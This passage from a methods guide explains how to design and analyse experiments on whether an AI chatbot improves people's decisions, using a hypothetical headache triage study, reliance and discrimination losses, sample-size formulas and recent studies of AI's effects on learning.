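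A separate unaided group avoids these problems, but it requires more participants and shows only the average effect. If 45% of participants answer correctly without the chatbot and 50% with it, the chatbot may have corrected 5 people in every 100, or corrected 15 and misled 10.

The headache study could combine the advantages of both designs by using three groups. One would answer twice without the chatbot, another would answer alone and then again with the chatbot, and the third would use the chatbot from the start. Comparing the final answers of the first two groups would separate the chatbot's effect from the benefit of reconsidering the question. Comparing the last two groups would show whether answering alone first changed the outcome.

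### The comparison

If people choose correctly in 50% of cases with a chatbot, the chatbot can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on what the other participants use.

| Comparison group | Correct in that group | Apparent effect of the chatbot | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 45% | +5 points | Does it add to what people know? |
| Web search | 49% | +1 point | Does it add to what they could look up? |
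| Usual sources | 51% | -1 point | Should they switch to it? |
| Nurse on a helpline | 70% | -20 points | Could it replace the helpline? |

To show that the chatbot supplied missing information, the study needs a comparison group that gets no help. To decide whether to offer the chatbot to patients, the hospital also needs a group that uses its usual sources, because few people with a worrying headache would consult nothing.

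Web search has become harder to use as a comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI, so people in the control group may get AI help too. Researchers could give the control group a search tool without AI answers, which would isolate the chatbot's effect but would not resemble what people use at home. They could instead allow ordinary search and record the pages people see, but then they would partly be comparing two kinds of AI.

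A human expert might do better than a chatbot because the expert gives better advice or because people are more willing to follow it. When the advice is a number, researchers can measure willingness by how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a percentage of the gap between the two. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters moved on average 44% of the way towards a human expert and 41% of the way towards a personal AI. If the difference in willingness were similarly small in the headache study, the nurse's 20-point advantage would probably come from what the nurse asked and said.

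### Groups that separate the links

Researchers can find out which link failed by showing some participants fixed text instead of having them talk to the model. The percentages below are also invented.

| Group | What participants see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The case only | 45% |
| Answer | The model's recommendation | 57% |
| Explanation | The model's reasons without its recommendation | 53% |
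| Both | The recommendation and the reasons | 60% |
| Fact | "A headache that peaks within a minute can mean bleeding." | 65% |
| Conversation | The chatbot, to use as they like | 50% |

In these results, one sentence stating the fact raised people's scores by 20 points, so they clearly lacked it and could use it. The model's prepared text raised scores by up to 15 points, so the model had most of what they needed, but conversation with the model raised them by only 5. The developers should then work on making the chatbot ask about the onset of pain, since a more knowledgeable model would not fix the main problem. If the fact had raised scores by only 1 point, people would either have known it already or been unable to apply it, and the chatbot could not have helped much by mentioning it.

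The fact can give away the answer if researchers show it only for patients who had a bleed. They should show it for patients with gradual headaches too, so that participants have to compare it with the case. The group with no help should read an irrelevant fact of similar length, in case any extra reading makes people more careful. The model's explanation can also reveal its recommendation. Researchers could check for this by asking other people to guess the recommendation from the explanation alone.

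*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes an experiment that varied both whether radiologists saw an AI's assessment and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Each of 159 radiologists read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four combinations. This design can show whether the AI helps less when the radiologist has the history, which would suggest that the AI and the history supply some of the same information.

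### Following the information through the conversation

Transcripts can show where information was lost. Suppose 200 people in the headache study each judge one patient with a bleed, first alone and then with the chatbot. Alone, 90 are right and 110 are wrong. For simplicity, assume that only the fact about sudden onset can correct a wrong answer.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
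|---|---|---|
| Wrong when answering alone | 110 | |
| The model states the fact when given the whole case | 105 | 5 |
| The fact appears in the conversation | 70 | 35 |
| The participant noticed it and saw that it applied | 45 | 25 |
| The participant changes to the right answer | 30 | 15 |

Suppose 90 of 200 people begin with the right answer. If the chatbot corrects 30 of the others and misleads 20 of the 90, then 100 people finish with the right answer. The overall score rises from 45% to 50%, but comparing each person's first and final answers also shows how many people the chatbot corrected and how many it misled.

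To fill in the second row, researchers give the same version of the model the full written case several times. Two raters who don't know the participants' final answers can judge whether each conversation contains the fact. The guidelines suggest requiring an agreement score of at least 0.7. To measure what participants noticed, researchers can ask them which warning signs the chatbot mentioned and whether this patient had any of them. They should ask after the final decision, because the question might draw participants' attention to the onset of pain.

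These counts show at which stage information is lost, but not what would happen if developers fixed that stage. The 45 people who noticed the fact may be more careful readers than the 25 who did not, and the 35 who never saw it might have missed it even if they had been shown it. Only a randomised comparison, such as one with the group that reads the fact directly, can show how many of them the fact would have helped.

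### Relying too little or on the wrong cases

The framework for measuring reliance by Guo and colleagues divides the payoff people lose into two parts. It applies when researchers know the person's unaided answer, the model's answer and the final choice between them. The calculation uses four average payoffs:

- R∅ is the payoff from always following the person or always following the model, whichever is better.
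- R is the payoff of an ideal reasoner who chooses between the two answers in each case, using everything visible.
- Rm is the payoff of the same reasoner when forced to side with the model exactly as often as people did.
- B is the payoff people actually earned.

The most that choosing case by case can add is Δ = R - R∅. The two losses are

reliance loss = (R - Rm) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm - B) / Δ

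Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the example of 100 cases near the start, the person and the model are both right in 40 cases and disagree in another 40. The model is right in 30 of the disagreements. Suppose people can see that 30 of the disagreements involve clear descriptions and 10 involve vague ones, and suppose the model is right in 27 of the clear cases but only 3 of the vague ones.

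| | Sides with the model | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model (R∅) | 40 of 40 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Ideal reasoner (R) | 30 of 40 | 40 + 27 + 7 = 74 |
| Ideal reasoner limited to 20 (Rm) | 20 of 40 | 40 + 18 + 1 + 7 = 66 |
| Actual person (B) | 20 of 40 | 62 |

The limited reasoner follows the model in 20 of the clear cases and gets 18 of them right. It keeps the person's answer in the other 10 clear cases, where it gets 1 right, and in the vague cases, where it gets 7 right.

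The actual person falls 12 cases short of the ideal, 8 because they follow the model too rarely and 4 because they follow it in the wrong cases. Dividing by Δ = 4 gives a reliance loss of 2 and a discrimination loss of 1. Telling this person how accurate the model is might reduce the reliance loss, which is the larger of the two. If the discrimination loss were larger, it would be more useful to tell them that the model does badly with vague descriptions.

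Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. On LSAT questions, people followed the AI somewhat too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal reasoner gained little from the people's answers. Researchers can calculate R and R∅ from a pilot study to avoid running a large trial of synergy where almost none is possible.

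The last experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Asking for a first answer may therefore lead people to rely on the model about the right amount without helping them see when it is wrong.

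When people are poor at telling good advice from bad, it may be better not to show them the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues (2026) collected a human and an AI judgement separately. They accepted the answer if the two agreed and asked another person to break the tie if they didn't. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It requires a second person for every disagreement, so a fair comparison should count the extra labour.

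The split between the two losses depends on how researchers estimate the ideal reasoner. If every case is unique, as with free text, a reasoner fitted to the study's own data can memorise who was right. In the example, R would then be 80 and Rm 70, so the person would appear to lose 10 cases through reliance and 8 through discrimination. Guo and colleagues recommend also making a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data not used to form the groups.

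The framework also assumes that people end up with either their own answer or the model's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces measures of this kind to research on AI that predicts a single label. Someone who talks to a chatbot may accept one of four suggestions or reach an answer that neither the person nor the chatbot had at the start. The framework is therefore better suited to the groups that see a fixed recommendation than to the group that has a conversation.

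### How many decisions the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 45% to 50% correct. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and want an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a real one. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₂ - p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. This gives

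n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Detecting a rise to 55% would take only about 390 decisions per group, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter. By the same formula, the Oxford trial's 600 responses per group could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points in how often people chose the right course of action. Everett and colleagues planned their trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders and found a 3-point difference (95% confidence interval -1.7 to 7.6). Their result is therefore weak evidence that the order makes no difference.

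Ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten decisions by different people. A cautious participant will tend to choose the hospital every time, so after a few answers, the next one is fairly predictable. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between their results is ρ, researchers should multiply the number of decisions by

1 + (m - 1)ρ

The table uses a correlation of 0.1.

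| Decisions per person | Decisions needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 2,180 | 440 |
| 10 | 2,960 | 300 |
| 40 | 7,640 | 190 |

A study that ignored this correlation would recruit 156 people to make ten decisions each, about half as many people as it needed. The number needed never falls below 156, however many decisions each person makes. Having each person work both with and without the chatbot can reduce the number needed, because differences in general ability mostly cancel out, but people may carry what they learned from the chatbot into the cases without it.

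The number of different patients matters for the same reason. If 1,560 people all judge the same two patients, the researchers learn a lot about those two cases and little about headaches in general.

The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the required sample size from 1,560 to about 2,650. They also estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as experienced and inexperienced users, takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect.

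*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach. Based on a trial of its own protocol, it concludes that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour and not seek statistical power. Observing 20 people closely would be a good way to find out that users never mention how fast their pain began, and it could help improve the chatbot before a larger trial. But 20 people would be too few to show the hospital whether decisions improve by 5 points.

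### Outcomes beyond accuracy

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose people make 20 mistakes in 100 cases with each of two chatbots. With the first, they miss 2 bleeds and make 18 unnecessary trips, losing 58 points under the payoffs above. With the second, they miss 10 bleeds and make 10 unnecessary trips, losing 210. The trial should therefore use the average payoff as its main outcome and report the two kinds of error separately.

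Researchers should record time too, since ten minutes with a chatbot may be worthwhile for a possible bleed but not for a mild cold.

Researchers can use participants' estimates of the chance of a bleed for more than explaining mistakes. Hullman and colleagues point out that if researchers reward these estimates with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, they can later apply other payoffs to the same estimates, for instance if doctors argue that the penalty for a missed bleed should be 100 points. Researchers can also use the estimates to check whether a chatbot makes people more certain without making them more accurate.

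Forcing participants to choose an answer can hide this last effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with advice declined 7% of the time. Stakes also made people with advice more accurate, because they overrode it more often. A study that doesn't reward good decisions may therefore exaggerate how readily people would follow a chatbot when the result matters to them.

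### A later test without the model

If the chatbot taught people that sudden onset matters, they should do better on new cases a week later without its help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a strong test of this kind with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. All could use the web and the library, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI.

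Everyone then took a test without any resources. Students who had worked without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, on a longer, unannounced test, the control group scored 50.0% and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (p = 0.068). The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays that day, again without AI.

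About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, compared with almost none of the others. The 7.2-point gain is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, and Contractor and Reyes estimate the effect of using it at 10.4 points. Students' ratings of their own knowledge were the same in both groups, so a survey would not have detected the gain.

The result after a week is uncertain, and some of the immediate gain may not be learning. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which the researchers estimate could explain about a fifth of the difference. Nobody broke them in the second session. Students who asked the AI to explain concepts seemed to keep their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. But the students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could be responsible.

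By contrast, other experiments have found that people did worse on their own after practising with an AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 while they practised fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In their second experiment, these people solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had practised alone. Most people given the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and nothing in the task rewarded them for learning.

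Their first experiment found a gap of 17 points, but a flaw in its design probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People who were bad at fractions could pass this check with the AI's answers but not alone, so it removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had the AI, and it removed similar shares of both groups. The headache study should likewise exclude people using only information collected before they use the chatbot.

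Differences in how long participants spend on a task can also distort the comparison. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had worked without AI scored 53% on a quiz about their work, and those who had used ChatGPT scored 41%. But on one task, the students without AI had worked for 11.4 minutes on average and the ChatGPT users for 5.9, so the students without AI may have remembered more simply because they spent longer on it. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit, and both groups spent about the same amount of time.

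The later test should require participants to know the fact itself, not just remember an earlier verdict. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a useful format. After a workplace task, all participants, including the control group, had to explain the root cause of the problem to a boss without AI, with a reward for good answers. In the headache study, participants could judge new patients and then explain to a friend which detail was decisive.

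### What each measure can show

The guidelines suggest that every claim name the participants, the condition they were assigned, the effect size, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the Middlebury experiment, the claim would be that allowing undergraduates at one college to use AI while studying raised their scores on an unaided test taken immediately afterwards by 7.2 points, compared with allowing only the web and library. The claim would not extend to patients, or to students who can choose how long to study.

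*From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) gives a broader taxonomy of usefulness, with dimensions grouped into performance, interaction, operations and governance. These cover matters such as accuracy, clear presentation, cost and privacy, which a buyer would also care about. No dimension measures the quality of the user's own decision, so a model could do well on all of them without giving users the information they needed.

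| Measure | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | The model has the information | A user would receive or use it |
| Difference between randomised groups | Access to the model changed decisions | Which link worked or failed |
| Answers before and after advice | How many people improved or got worse | The model's effect, without a group that answers twice alone |
| Group given the fact directly | People lacked the fact and could use it | The model would have mentioned it |
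| Transcript scores | Where the information stopped | Whether fixing that stage would help |
| Reliance and discrimination loss | Whether people follow the model too much, too little or in the wrong cases | Why they do so |
| Later test without the model | People learned something they can reuse | The original decision was better |
| Cost, speed and privacy | An organisation could run the system | Anyone decides better with it |
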